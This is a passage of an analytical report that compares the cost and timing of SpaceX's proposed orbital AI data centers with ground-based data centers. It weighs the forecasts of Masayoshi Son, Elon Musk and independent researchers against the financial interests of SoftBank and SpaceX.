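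The researchers expect the price of launch to reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035 because SpaceX's lowest price has fallen by around 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. To reach $200 on that trend, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tons, which would take about 1,800 Starship flights, or an average of 180 a year. If it launched 72% less, the price would still fall to about $300 per kilogram.

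Falcon 9's price has not followed this trend. By Google's count, SpaceX had launched a total of about 400 tons when it introduced Falcon Heavy, its larger rocket, in 2018. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025 alone, according to Zou and Burch, enough to carry about 2,800 tons at 17 tons a flight. The total has therefore doubled at least three times since 2018, which should have cut the price roughly in half. The list price rose from $62 million to $74 million, although it fell slightly after adjusting for inflation. SpaceX has probably kept most of the savings as profit.

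Launch prices fell sharply in the past when SpaceX introduced a new rocket, and Starship could lower them again. Competition might also force SpaceX to charge less, as Google's researchers expect. But Blue Origin's New Glenn, one of the rockets they had in mind, exploded on the launchpad during a ground test in May 2026.

### An engineer's estimate and an analyst's

Turyshev is more cautious. He finds that building and launching a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt would have to cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match his range of costs on the ground, excluding chips in both cases. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

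Turyshev's $250 limit covers both building and launching the satellite, while Google's $200 covers launch alone. If building the satellite cost $150, launch could cost no more than $100.

He also warns that communications and operations will use up part of the budget. Every extra $1,000 per kilowatt lowers his limit by $25 per kilogram. Communications should be cheap for text. A satellite sending a million answers an hour would transmit about 88,000 gigabytes a year. Even at 10 cents per gigabyte, more than ten times the relay price in Turyshev's example, that would cost less than $9,000. Communications would cost much more for services that constantly exchange data with the ground.

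Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* calculates that launching a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors would cost $74,000 per processor on a Falcon 9 and $1,600 on Starship at $100 per kilogram. An Nvidia H100 costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000, so the launch cost would fall from about twice the chip's price to about a twentieth of it.

This contrast makes Starship look better than it should, because the Falcon 9 figure is a price customers pay now and the Starship figure is a target. The calculation also implies a mass of only 16 kg per processor, while a two-ton AI1 with 72 processors would weigh 28 kg per processor. With Turyshev's mass, the figure would be 67 kg, and launch would cost $6,700 per processor even at $100 per kilogram. But the chips on AI1 are more powerful than an H100, so the number of processors is a poor measure of how much computing each launch delivers.

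Futurum's *SpaceX S-1* similarly says that orbital data centers now cost significantly more than those on the ground, but that SpaceX would have a strong advantage if Starship's launch price fell below $100 per kilogram. That price alone would not be enough, since computing on a satellite that is heavy or expensive to build would still cost more than computing on the ground.

### Why the estimates disagree

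The estimates differ mostly because they use different launch prices and masses and include different costs. The lifetime of the satellite and its chips matters just as much. The table starts with the light satellite at a launch price of $500 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Yearly cost per kW | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,800 | – |
| Building costs $1,000 per kilogram instead of $500 | $12,800 | 19% |
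| The satellite and its chips last three years | $17,500 | 62% |
| 10% of satellites fail each year | $13,700 | 27% |
| Chips wait six months before starting work | $11,600 | 7% |

The failure row uses Turyshev's formula, which averages the output of satellites that fail at a steady rate over five years. At a failure rate of 20% a year, the increase would be 58%. He applies these penalties only to the cost of the satellite, but they should also apply to the cost of the chips, which are lost when a satellite fails.

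Satellite failures could easily erase orbit's advantage in the one case where it was cheaper than the ground. If about 4% of satellites failed each year, the two would cost the same. SpaceX may be able to keep failures below that rate. Zou and Burch put the failure rate of individual Starlink satellites at around 10%. If those failures were spread evenly over five years, the fleet would lose about 5% of its output, and orbit would still be slightly cheaper. But AI1 is much more complicated than a Starlink satellite, and its computer could fail while everything else still works.

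Turyshev also considers chips becoming outdated. He calculates a total penalty of 93% if chips on the ground improve by 20% a year and 10% of satellites fail. That overstates orbit's disadvantage, because chips on the ground become outdated just as fast, although they are easier to replace.

Waiting for a launch is expensive because AI chips cost so much. The table assumes $3.4 million for each satellite's computer, but at Foxconn's 2026 price of $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack, the type AI1's computer is based on, each month of waiting would waste about $180,000. A six-month wait would use up almost two-thirds of the $1.7 million budget. SpaceX could reduce this cost by installing the chips just before launch, if it can test the finished satellite quickly.

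A shortage of power on the satellite would have a similar effect. The site that Foxconn's chairman described has 281 kW for each rack, including cooling and other overheads, while AI1 supplies an average of 120 kW. Unless the space version uses much less power than the standard rack, SpaceX will have to run it well below full speed. Every 10% of output lost from a $9.1 million computer wastes about $220,000 a year, more than half of what a satellite saves by avoiding the ground site and electricity. SpaceX might do better with cheaper chips or a more powerful satellite.

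### When would orbit match the ground?

To match the cost of a typical data center on the ground, SpaceX would have to build and launch a satellite for a combined cost below about $850 per kilogram, and that is for a satellite that weighs only two tons and works for five years. It would also have to launch the chips soon after buying them and supply them with enough power.

SpaceX has not met any of these conditions with an AI satellite. The five-year life is the most plausible, given Google's radiation test and SpaceX's experience with Starlink. The low weight is much less certain, since AI1 would have to weigh less per unit of power than a Starlink satellite. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* offers a way to save weight, but nobody has flown the design.

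Starship's contract price of $600–900 would use most or all of the $850 limit, leaving little or nothing for hardware. Launches could cost SpaceX much less once it reuses both stages. Google estimates $60 per kilogram if parts fly ten times, which would be about $120 if the rocket carried 100 tons instead of 200. At either cost, launch would no longer prevent data centers in orbit from competing with those on the ground.

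The limit is higher for companies that cannot get power on the ground. If a $3.4 million computer would otherwise sit unused for a year, its owner could afford about $800,000 more per satellite. That would raise the limit to around $1,250 per kilogram, enough to cover $600–750 for a Starship launch and $500 to build the satellite. Orbit could therefore make sense for some buyers before it is cheaper in general, if SpaceX has satellites ready when they need them.

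The less data centers cost to build on the ground, the less a satellite can cost and still compete, and SpaceX itself may be one of the cheapest builders. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an early draft of the company's prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus II, its data center complex in and around Memphis, at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX later removed the figure, which may not cover every cost of the site. If it is accurate and other costs stay the same, building and launching a two-ton satellite would have to cost no more than about $300 per kilogram to compete with SpaceX's Memphis data centers.

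## Will the AI race be decided before orbital computing arrives?

The AI race will probably not be decided before orbital computing arrives, if it lasts as long as Son expects. His slogan, "He who strikes first wins", holds only if large-scale computing in orbit is ten or more years away, the AI contest ends before then, and an early lead in compute lasts. Independent forecasts mostly put useful amounts of orbital computing in the first half of the 2030s, later than Musk says but sooner than Son does. The evidence that an early lead lasts is even weaker.

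### When could orbital computing arrive?

SpaceX moved its dates earlier during 2026. In its January application to the FCC, the company said only that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing "within a few years", according to Scientific American. In its prospectus, it said deployment could begin "as early as 2028". On 24 August, Musk wrote on X that a computer designed with Nvidia would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028". Ehsan (2026), in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*, points out that companies tend to be cautious in regulatory filings and ambitious on social media. But Griessel reports that in September SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, also gave investors a 2027 date for the first satellites.

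The most detailed independent forecast is *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Musk estimated two and a half to three years, which Forethought extended to three to five because SpaceX deliberately sets ambitious schedules. Forethought expects orbit to supply no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s.

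| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | First AI1 launch | Late 2027 |
| Musk | "Significant scale" | 2028 |
| Forethought | Costs that match the ground, if Starship stays on track | 2029–2031 |
| Jeff Thornburg, former SpaceX engineer | Mass production | After 2030 |
| Google's researchers | A launch price of $200 per kilogram | About 2035 |
| Son | Large-scale results | 2036 or later |

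Son's date is the latest in the table. Google comes closest to agreeing with him, though its test satellites could reach orbit before AI1. The Next Web reports that they are planned for early 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also questioned whether Starmind could provide a meaningful amount of computing, but his opinion is weak evidence because he competes with Musk and depends on Son's money.

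Even Forethought's pessimistic scenario is much faster than Son's forecast. It assumes that SpaceX cannot reuse Starship rapidly until mid-2030 and has only 18 of the rockets in 2031, each flying every six days. Those 1,095 launches would carry about 4 GW of computing into orbit that year. Forethought calls this negligible next to the roughly 100 GW that builders may add on the ground by 2030. Son never said how much computing he would count as large-scale, but 4 GW is about four times the capacity of the largest AI data centers running today.

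The scenario may not be pessimistic enough. It assumes that SpaceX could go from early reuse to three launches a day within about a year, and Forethought admits it has few good precedents for such estimates. In its optimistic scenario, SpaceX reuses Starship rapidly by 2027 and has at least 48 of them by early 2028. Starship met one condition for this in September, when it released its first V3 Starlink satellites. But SpaceX has not achieved rapid reuse, since no upper stage has flown twice.

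### Musk's record on dates

Musk has often been years late with new machines:

- **Falcon Heavy:** In April 2011 he announced this rocket and expected it to fly around 2013. It first flew in February 2018.
- **Robotaxis:** In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.
- **Starship:** On 28 September 2019 he said he wanted Starship to reach orbit in less than six months. It did so exactly seven years later.

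These delays range from about five years to almost seven. If Musk's 2028 date for "significant scale" slipped by as much, it would fall between 2033 and 2035, still before Son's date. Both rockets did eventually fly, but the comparison may be too favorable to Musk, because two of the three dates were for a first flight, which is easier than a large constellation.

SpaceX has done much better at increasing production of things it already knows how to make. It launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019 and had about 9,600 in orbit by March 2026. It has also met some recent target dates. In June, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that Starship would start carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, and it did.

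Starmind needs both kinds of success. SpaceX has to finish a new rocket and a new satellite before it can use its skill at mass production, so the longest delays will probably come with the first few hundred satellites.

### How many launches would one gigawatt take?

Launching one gigawatt of AI1 satellites would take about 143 Starship flights, based on SpaceX's figures. The SpaceX page on Starmind lists 70 kW of computing per ton, so 1 GW would weigh about 14,300 tons. SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry 100 tons.

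If the 70 kW is peak rather than average power, each ton supplies 56 kW on average, and the number of launches rises to 179. The table also includes the 100 kW per ton that SpaceX assumes for its long-term plans, and the heavier satellites in Turyshev's engineering study.

| Satellite | Tons per GW | Launches of 100 tons |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's long-term assumption | 10,000 | 100 |
| AI1, if 70 kW per ton is average power | 14,300 | 143 |
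| AI1, if 70 kW per ton is peak power | 17,900 | 179 |
| Turyshev's range | 34,000–59,000 | 340–590 |

Forethought's slow scenario works out to 274 launches per gigawatt. If each launch carried 150 tons, the load Forethought expects from a fully reusable Starship, the satellites would weigh 41 kg per kilowatt. That is almost exactly Turyshev's typical value and about three times the figure SpaceX claims for AI1.

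The AI1 specification may also have changed since June. Ehsan puts the first satellite's average power at 175 kW instead of 120 kW, which would cut the number of satellites needed for 1 GW from about 8,300 to 5,700. The number of launches would fall only if the new version supplied more power per ton, and SpaceX has not published that version's weight.

Even the lightest of these options, 1 GW of AI1 satellites, would weigh almost twice as much as the roughly 7,400 tons SpaceX had put into orbit from its founding to March 2026. The 143 Starship launches required would take almost 13 years at one flight every 33 days, the interval SpaceX is aiming for in December.

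To launch a gigawatt of orbital computing in one year, SpaceX would have to fly Starship about as often as it flew Falcon 9 in 2025. Falcon 9 took 15 years from its first flight to reach that rate. Starship could reach it sooner, because SpaceX now has far more experience with reuse. Still, "significant scale" in 2028 looks very unlikely if it means a gigawatt. SpaceX has announced a $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana, but expects no launch there before 2029.

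Orbital data centers would start to matter at roughly one gigawatt of new capacity a year. The IEA's forecast implies that the average power draw of the world's data centers will grow by about 11 GW a year until 2030. Forethought treats a tenth of new capacity as a meaningful share, which would be about 1.1 GW a year.

If satellites last five years, SpaceX could not build up more than 5 GW at that rate, because from the sixth year every launch would only replace worn-out satellites. Amazon warned in its objection filed with the FCC that SpaceX would need 550 replacement satellites a day to maintain the full constellation.

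SpaceX's long-term goal is 100 GW a year. The prospectus says this would take thousands of launches and about a million tons of satellites each year, and that the timeline may be "difficult or impossible to determine".

Son's forecast of ten years or more is therefore a reasonable guess for tens of gigawatts but too pessimistic for the first gigawatt, which could plausibly be in orbit by the early 2030s.

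### Will the contest be over by then?

AI is advancing fast enough that someone could win the race within ten years. Son expects artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within the next decade, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). If the first company to build it could use it to extend its lead, the race might end quickly, and orbital data centers that arrived a few years later would be too late to help anyone catch up.

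That would be a stronger argument than Son's comparison with the internet, but he did not make it when asked about space. However, AI that powerful might help engineers build rockets and satellites much faster. Forethought's forecast deliberately leaves this possibility out, so it is of little use for predicting what happens if Son is right about superintelligence.

Companies' spending also suggests that they see the next few years as critical. SpaceX put $7.7 billion of capital into AI in the first three months of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. Investors may not fund spending at that pace for ten years, and companies that run out of money would drop out of the race.

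But Son's other remarks, about monthly changes of leader and "10-fold, a hundred-fold" growth, describe a contest that has barely begun. The next day he said, "The AI world has only been around for about three years" (Seo, 2026, *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire*).

By Son's own timetable, orbital data centers could arrive before the AI race is decided. He says the internet's winners were settled in its first ten-odd years. If AI is three years old and follows the same pattern, the race will last until at least the mid-2030s. Musk's target of 2028 would fall about halfway through. Even if SpaceX's satellites were five years late, they would arrive before the race ended, though perhaps too late to change the result.

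Growth on the scale Son expects would also make today's capacity less important. If AI computing grows tenfold in the ten years after 2026, nine-tenths of the capacity in use in 2036 will have been added during that decade. And if chips last about five years, almost all of those running in 2036 will have been made after 2026.

### Does an early lead in compute last?

SpaceX agrees with Son that compute will decide the race. Its prospectus says that "AI leadership will be defined by the ability to rapidly scale compute capacity". Son and Musk disagree about where to build that capacity.

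SpaceX's own position is evidence against this view. The company believes it owns the largest AI training data centers on Earth, but Son left it out when he named the three companies competing hardest, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of those three, Anthropic, rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX. A company's place in the race therefore doesn't depend only on how many computers it owns.

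Leads in AI models have also become shorter. Miyakawa told the shareholders that open models, which the public can download and modify, took 33 months to match OpenAI's GPT-3. He thought they might match GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for computer security, in only about five months. He was explaining why SoftBank needed to move quickly on security, but if competitors can copy an advance in five months, being first is worth much less than Son suggests.

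xAI is a more ambiguous case. Musk founded it in 2023, well after OpenAI and Google had begun, and SpaceX says its Grok models matched the best in scientific reasoning within two years of the first release. That shows a late entrant can catch up. But xAI did so partly by building a very large data center very fast, which supports Son's emphasis on construction.

The internet's history supports only half of Son's argument. Most of the biggest winners did appear within about a decade of the web's opening to the public in the early 1990s, but many of them overtook companies that had started earlier. Google started four years after Yahoo, in which Son was an early investor, and Facebook came after Friendster and MySpace.

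Son could have made a better case for moving first by pointing to sites and power. Chips become outdated in a few years, but a grid connection and a building can last for decades. If power stays scarce, a company that secures several gigawatts in 2026 can keep installing new chips in the same buildings while its competitors wait for power. That advantage would last even if the lead in AI models kept changing.

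### What have Stargate and SoftBank built?

Son's alternative is to build "right now", so his own projects should also be judged by what is already running. OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners announced Stargate in January 2025 and promised to invest $500 billion over four years. In September 2025 they said they had plans for nearly 7 GW and would secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year, but securing a site is much easier than opening one.

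| Project | Planned size | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (Stargate) | 1.2 GW | First buildings in use since September 2025 |
| New Mexico (Stargate) | 2.45 GW | Under construction, with power delays |
| Ohio (SoftBank) | 10 GW | Planned, with OpenAI as the likely tenant |
| France (SoftBank) | 5 GW | Planned |

These four projects add up to almost 19 GW, and only Abilene has started work. SoftBank also has two smaller Stargate sites, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. In September 2025 the partners said those two could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027.

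The power shortage affects Son's side of the argument. At the New Mexico site, also called Project Jupiter, the builders chose to generate electricity on site with fuel cells, which make power from gas without burning it. In July, ServerNews (2026) cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that trouble getting the gas there could delay the project by one or two years.

In September, Oracle, which is to own the chips, sent the developer a force majeure notice over energy delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Such a notice warns that events outside a company's control may stop it from meeting a contract. Oracle says it is keeping the existing opening date, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

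Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated a week before Oracle's notice, projects that the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028. If that slipped by another one or two years, the site would open in 2029 or 2030, around the time Forethought thinks orbital computing could start to compete on cost.

OpenAI has also had to delay a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast because of a problem with the utility, according to Skibell's *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (2026). The site would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. iNews24, citing the Financial Times, reports that at least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026. According to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), the Stargate program still had to prove, 18 months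 after its launch, that it could turn its plans into working infrastructure.

SoftBank's largest project is in Ohio, and Son says it will use as much power as ten nuclear reactors. In August, OpenAI agreed to lease a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Ten reactors produce roughly 10 GW, which suggests that this is the same project. Having a tenant makes construction more likely, but the campus would use about ten times as much power as the largest AI data centers running today.

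In Japan, where Miyakawa wants to concentrate, SoftBank Corp. has built much less. It has installed just over 10,000 graphics processors, about as many as 140 AI1 satellites would carry. It has already sold all the computing capacity of its planned data center in Sakai, near Osaka, and another in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, should open by March 2027. The day after his remarks on space, Son said Japan was "lagging behind" in data centers.

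Son's projects are late, but building on the ground is still far ahead of building in orbit. Matching the computing capacity of the New Mexico site alone would take about 20,000 AI1 satellites and 350 to 440 Starship launches. Even if the site opens two years late, SpaceX would have to launch Starship more than twice a week for about three years to match it.

### SpaceX is also building on the ground

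Son's argument treats Earth and orbit as alternatives, but Musk is also building data centers on Earth without waiting for orbital ones. SpaceX's two Colossus complexes, in and around Memphis, already provide about 1 GW. The company opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days, using an old factory building, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. It compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because SpaceX started with an existing building.

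In September Johnsen said that SpaceX aimed to have 5 to 10 GW of data centers on the ground by 2027, according to Griessel. SpaceX would need about 42,000 AI1 satellites to match the lower figure. If it meets both its targets for 2027, nearly all its computing will still be on Earth.

The ground target may be as optimistic as the orbital one. SpaceX would have to add at least four times its June capacity by the end of 2027, while competing with Stargate for the same turbines, transformers and memory. It has a good record of building quickly, but it has never built at that scale.

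SpaceX also rents out its ground-based computers. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Space Insider puts the combined value of SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google at more than $70 billion if they run to full term.

Renting out computers makes SpaceX less dependent on its own AI models winning the race, because it can earn money from whichever company is ahead. If the satellites arrive in 2033 instead of 2028, SpaceX will have missed the years when power on Earth was scarcest, but it would still have taken part in the race. The orbital project would hurt SpaceX's position on the ground mainly by taking chips, money and engineers it could have used in Memphis.

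## What do Son and Musk stand to gain from their positions?

Both men's forecasts favor their own companies. SoftBank Group has invested almost $65 billion in OpenAI and plans huge data centers on the ground that OpenAI would rent. SpaceX sold its shares partly on the promise of computing in orbit, and would launch every satellite itself. These interests are a good reason to check both men's claims, especially about dates, but they don't make either man wrong.

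### Son's money is on the ground

OpenAI is Son's largest bet. SoftBank Group had invested $34.6 billion in the company by February 2026, when it agreed to add $30 billion in three equal payments, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The full $64.6 billion buys about 13% of OpenAI. At the end of September, before the last payment, SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion, a paper gain of $45 billion, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026).

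SoftBank records changes in the value of its OpenAI stake as profits or losses every quarter. The stake produced about two-thirds of SoftBank's investment profits between April and December 2025, based on the figures in Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group's Net Profit Grows Fivefold in April-Dec* (2026). With the last payment included, the stake is worth roughly $110 billion, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost SoftBank about $11 billion.

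Computing in orbit would not necessarily make OpenAI less valuable, though. OpenAI needs compute and could rent it from satellites, just as Anthropic already rents chips from SpaceX. OpenAI would suffer mainly if SpaceX kept the cheap computing for its own Grok models, or if OpenAI had committed to expensive data centers on the ground.

SoftBank has more to lose on its data centers. Son chairs Stargate, to which SoftBank initially committed $19 billion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Singh adds that SB Energy, the SoftBank company behind the Ohio campus, expects to build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. He gives its size as 8 GW, rather than the 10 GW reported in August. At $12–15 billion per GW, the site alone would cost about $100–120 billion, excluding chips.

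That lease would run well into the 2040s, long after Son expects large-scale results in space. If data centers in orbit became much cheaper in the late 2030s, OpenAI could be paying too much rent, and SoftBank would struggle to find another tenant at the same price. Son therefore has a reason to want lenders and tenants to believe that orbital data centers are many years away. He also asks shareholders to look far ahead when it suits SoftBank. The day after he dismissed events ten-odd years away, he set a target to raise the group's net asset value to $6.4 trillion over the next 16 years.

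Son made his remarks about space to shareholders of SoftBank Corp., which has data centers and plans to start making a new type of battery in 2027, first for its own sites and later for sale. It hopes to sell more than 100 billion yen of batteries in fiscal 2030, according to SoftBank's transcript. A lasting power shortage on Earth would help that business. The shareholders had asked several times that morning why their shares were doing so badly. Miyakawa thought investors doubted that the company's AI spending would pay off, so Son was speaking to people who wanted reassurance about data centers on the ground.

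Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank Group mostly owns, is an exception because its business depends on how many processors companies build, wherever they put them. The 36 conventional processors in Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy use Arm's architecture, so SoftBank would presumably earn a little from every Starmind satellite that carried a Kyber Galaxy.

### How SoftBank is paying for it

SoftBank has borrowed heavily to make these investments, which gives Son another reason to sound confident. One of the loans was in trouble when he spoke in June. SoftBank had sought $10 billion against its OpenAI stake in the spring, then cut its target to as little as $6 billion in May because several lenders could not agree on the value of shares in an unlisted company. The smaller loan also stalled. By July SoftBank was asking for $10 billion again and offering to guarantee the debt, according to Stanciuc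 (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*.

It got the money that summer. The next table shows the main borrowing of 2026, based on *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Borrowing | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, signed in March | $40 billion available, $30 billion drawn | SoftBank said it would repay the last $25.9 billion on 15 September |
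| Loan tied to OpenAI shares | $10 billion | Stalled in the spring, signed in the summer |
| Two-year bank loan | $11.87 billion | Signed in September with about 20 banks; the target was $10 billion |
| Junk bonds | Over $11 billion | Sold in September, the largest such corporate sale on record |

A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with longer-term money. Junk bonds pay higher interest because rating agencies consider the borrower more likely to default. Lenders were still willing to finance Son after June, but the rating agency S&P had already lowered its outlook on SoftBank's credit because of the OpenAI investment, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'* (2026).

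Singh explains that the stated collateral for the $10 billion loan is a cash account, and that SoftBank has not formally pledged its OpenAI shares, which news reports often describe as the security. But if the shares lose a lot of value, SoftBank may still have to add cash or repay the loan. It could need money just when its largest investment is doing badly.

SoftBank also aims to keep its total net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. If the ratio were 20%, the holdings could lose a fifth of their value before SoftBank reached the first limit and 43% before it reached the second. A fall in the value of AI companies raises the ratio even if SoftBank borrows nothing more, so Son has good reason to defend that value in public.

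SoftBank Group lost $7 billion between July and September, according to Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026). It also reported that changing its orders for power-generation equipment for American AI data centers cost $3.7 billion over six months. That amount would pay the electricity bill of a 1 GW site for more than six years in Epoch AI's cost model. Getting a power supply built can be an expensive risk, even though electricity may be only 7% of the cost of AI.

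It isn't clear which project caused the cost. Wilkins, citing the Financial Times, links it to the Ohio campus, but also reports that SoftBank later denied any connection with Ohio.

### What Musk gains from orbit

Musk needs investors to believe in orbital computing more than Son needs them to doubt it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Morningstar analyst Nicolas Owens estimated that buyers in SpaceX's share offering paid a premium of $72 per share for its orbital data center ambitions. That is almost half the $150 opening-day price reported in Gizmodo's *Softbank CEO Shoots Down Musk’s Plan for Orbital Data Centers*.

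Owens's $72 estimate depends on how likely he thinks success is. He wrote that it would move closer to the offering price if investors considered competitive orbital data centers more likely. Morningstar gave a 7% probability to its best case, in which reusable rockets and orbital computing win SpaceX a significant share of the data center market. An investor who thought that outcome much more likely could reasonably have paid the full price.

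SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion, including about $26.5 trillion for AI, according to Gizmodo. Even if most AI computing stayed on the ground, a small share of that market would justify a very high valuation. SpaceX also warned in the prospectus that orbital computing might never be profitable.

The share price has since fallen, but Son's remarks can't explain much of the early drop. *SpaceX股价下跌2.2%* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻, links to the newspaper's report of an 8% fall on 22 June. Son spoke in Tokyo late on the morning of 23 June, after New York trading on the 22nd had ended. The shares briefly dipped below $150 in the next American session and then recovered.

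SpaceX's Class A shares were at $127.44 by 27 November, down from $145.23 thirty days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). That was 15% below the opening-day price, even though the FCC had approved Starmind two days before. The shares fell another 2.2% on 4 December. Technology shares dropped sharply in November, so the decline doesn't clearly reflect investors' views of orbital data centers. SoftBank's shares did worse, losing nearly half their value between June and mid-November.

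Starmind would also bring SpaceX more launch business. According to Begeek, TechCrunch journalist Sean O'Kane pointed out that having to replace the satellites every few years would guarantee more launches. SpaceX already depends on launching its own satellites. Begeek reports that the company has 80–90% of the world launch market and that this share would be much lower without Starlink.

If AI1 satellites last five years, replacing them would take about 29 to 36 Starship flights a year for a 1 GW constellation, and around 3,400 to 4,200 a year for the full million satellites.

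But SpaceX can't profit from launching its own satellites unless customers pay for the computing. Frequent launches would spread the cost of rocket factories and launch sites over more flights, making Starship cheaper for everything else SpaceX does. The advantage O'Kane identified is therefore real, but it wouldn't make Starmind viable if the computing were too expensive to sell.

Musk is better protected than Son against being wrong, because SpaceX would still have its Memphis data centers if the orbital ones failed. SoftBank has no comparable investment in orbital computing, though Arm might earn money from it.

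### What an interest does to a claim

Anthony Ha, another participant in the discussion Begeek describes, observed that technology leaders tend to predict futures that suit their businesses. This makes their predictions weaker evidence. If Son would have dismissed data centers in orbit whether or not they were promising, listeners learn little from his dismissal. They still have no reason to believe the opposite, because a convenient prediction can be correct.

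Son's and Musk's interests should cause the most doubt about their timelines. Son gave no calculation for his forecast of ten years or more, so people have to rely on his judgment, and the same is true of Musk's forecast of two or three years. Son's investments don't weaken his 7% figure, because outsiders can check it and it matches a cost model that has nothing to do with SoftBank.

Son's and Musk's interests may also follow from their beliefs. SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024, more than a year before SpaceX applied to launch Starmind. Son may have invested where he already thought AI would grow. Musk has run a rocket company since 2002 and has probably long found it natural to look for solutions in space.

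People who speak against their own interests deserve more attention. Jeff Bezos, who owns the rocket company Blue Origin, would profit from data centers in orbit, but Gizmodo reports that he expected people to start building large ones within the next two decades, a much less urgent forecast than Musk's. Miyakawa, who sells computing on the ground, told his shareholders that Musk would succeed in the end. This is useful evidence that the technical problems can be solved, although Miyakawa also had a commercial reason to be polite.

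### Quarrels and contracts

Miyakawa's company is a SpaceX customer. In April 2026 it launched SoftBank Starlink Direct, which lets phones send and receive data by satellite in mountains and at sea, where ordinary masts don't reach. The SoftBank equipment awaiting a SpaceX rocket is part of a plan to connect satellites with high-flying aircraft by laser. SoftBank Corp. developed the laser equipment with NICT, a Japanese government research institute.

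Although these deals don't commit Son to Musk's view of data centers, they make it misleading to describe the two men simply as enemies. SoftBank objects to moving data centers into space, but it is happy to pay SpaceX for communications, which it can already sell to phone customers.

Son and Musk met in 2017 to discuss a SoftBank investment in Tesla. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that the talks broke down over ownership. There is no sign that the failed deal influenced what Son said about space nine years later.

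The dispute over Stargate was more public. After Son announced the project at the White House in January 2025, Musk wrote on X that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that this was wrong and that Musk knew it. Musk named no source, and outsiders could not check how much money SoftBank had secured at the time.

Musk was wrong if he meant that Son couldn't raise the money. By mid-September 2026, SoftBank had raised about $37 billion that year from bonds and loans, according to Bloomberg data that Stanciuc cites. But Musk's doubts about how Son would pay were more reasonable than his figure, because SoftBank had to borrow this money and put much of it into OpenAI shares rather than Stargate's buildings.

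Altman, who shares Son's doubts about Starmind, helped found OpenAI with Musk in 2015, and the two later became bitter opponents in court. Altman also has a more practical reason to side with Son, whose company is an investor in OpenAI and is to be its landlord in Ohio.

### Son's record as a judge of bold bets

Son has made some of the best and worst technology investments of the past thirty years:

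- **Alibaba:** SoftBank invested $20 million in the Chinese online retailer in 2000. The stake was worth tens of billions of dollars when Alibaba listed in New York in 2014.
- **Arm:** SoftBank bought the company for about $32 billion in 2016. Miyakawa credits Son's investments in Arm and OpenAI for the rise in SoftBank Group's shares up to June 2026.
- **WeWork:** SoftBank put more than $10 billion into the office-rental company, which was worth $47 billion on paper in 2019. It filed for bankruptcy in 2023.
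- **Nvidia:** SoftBank sold a large stake in 2019, before the AI boom. It later bought back in, and sold its whole holding again in October 2025 for $5.83 billion, partly to pay for OpenAI, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

Son's investment record is less useful for judging his forecasts than it may appear. An investor can lose everything on many companies and still get rich if one grows a thousandfold, as Alibaba did. Son's success shows that he is willing to take large risks and sometimes recognizes an exceptional company early, but it does not show that he can predict when a new technology will be ready.

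Kirsten Korosec, who took part in the same discussion as O'Kane and Ha, found it ironic that Son, who is known for spectacular gambles, was questioning Musk's. Begeek's article suggests that this reputation gives Son's doubts more weight. It would if he had been looking for a bold investment and decided that even he couldn't accept this one, but he has already bet on data centers that would compete with Musk's.

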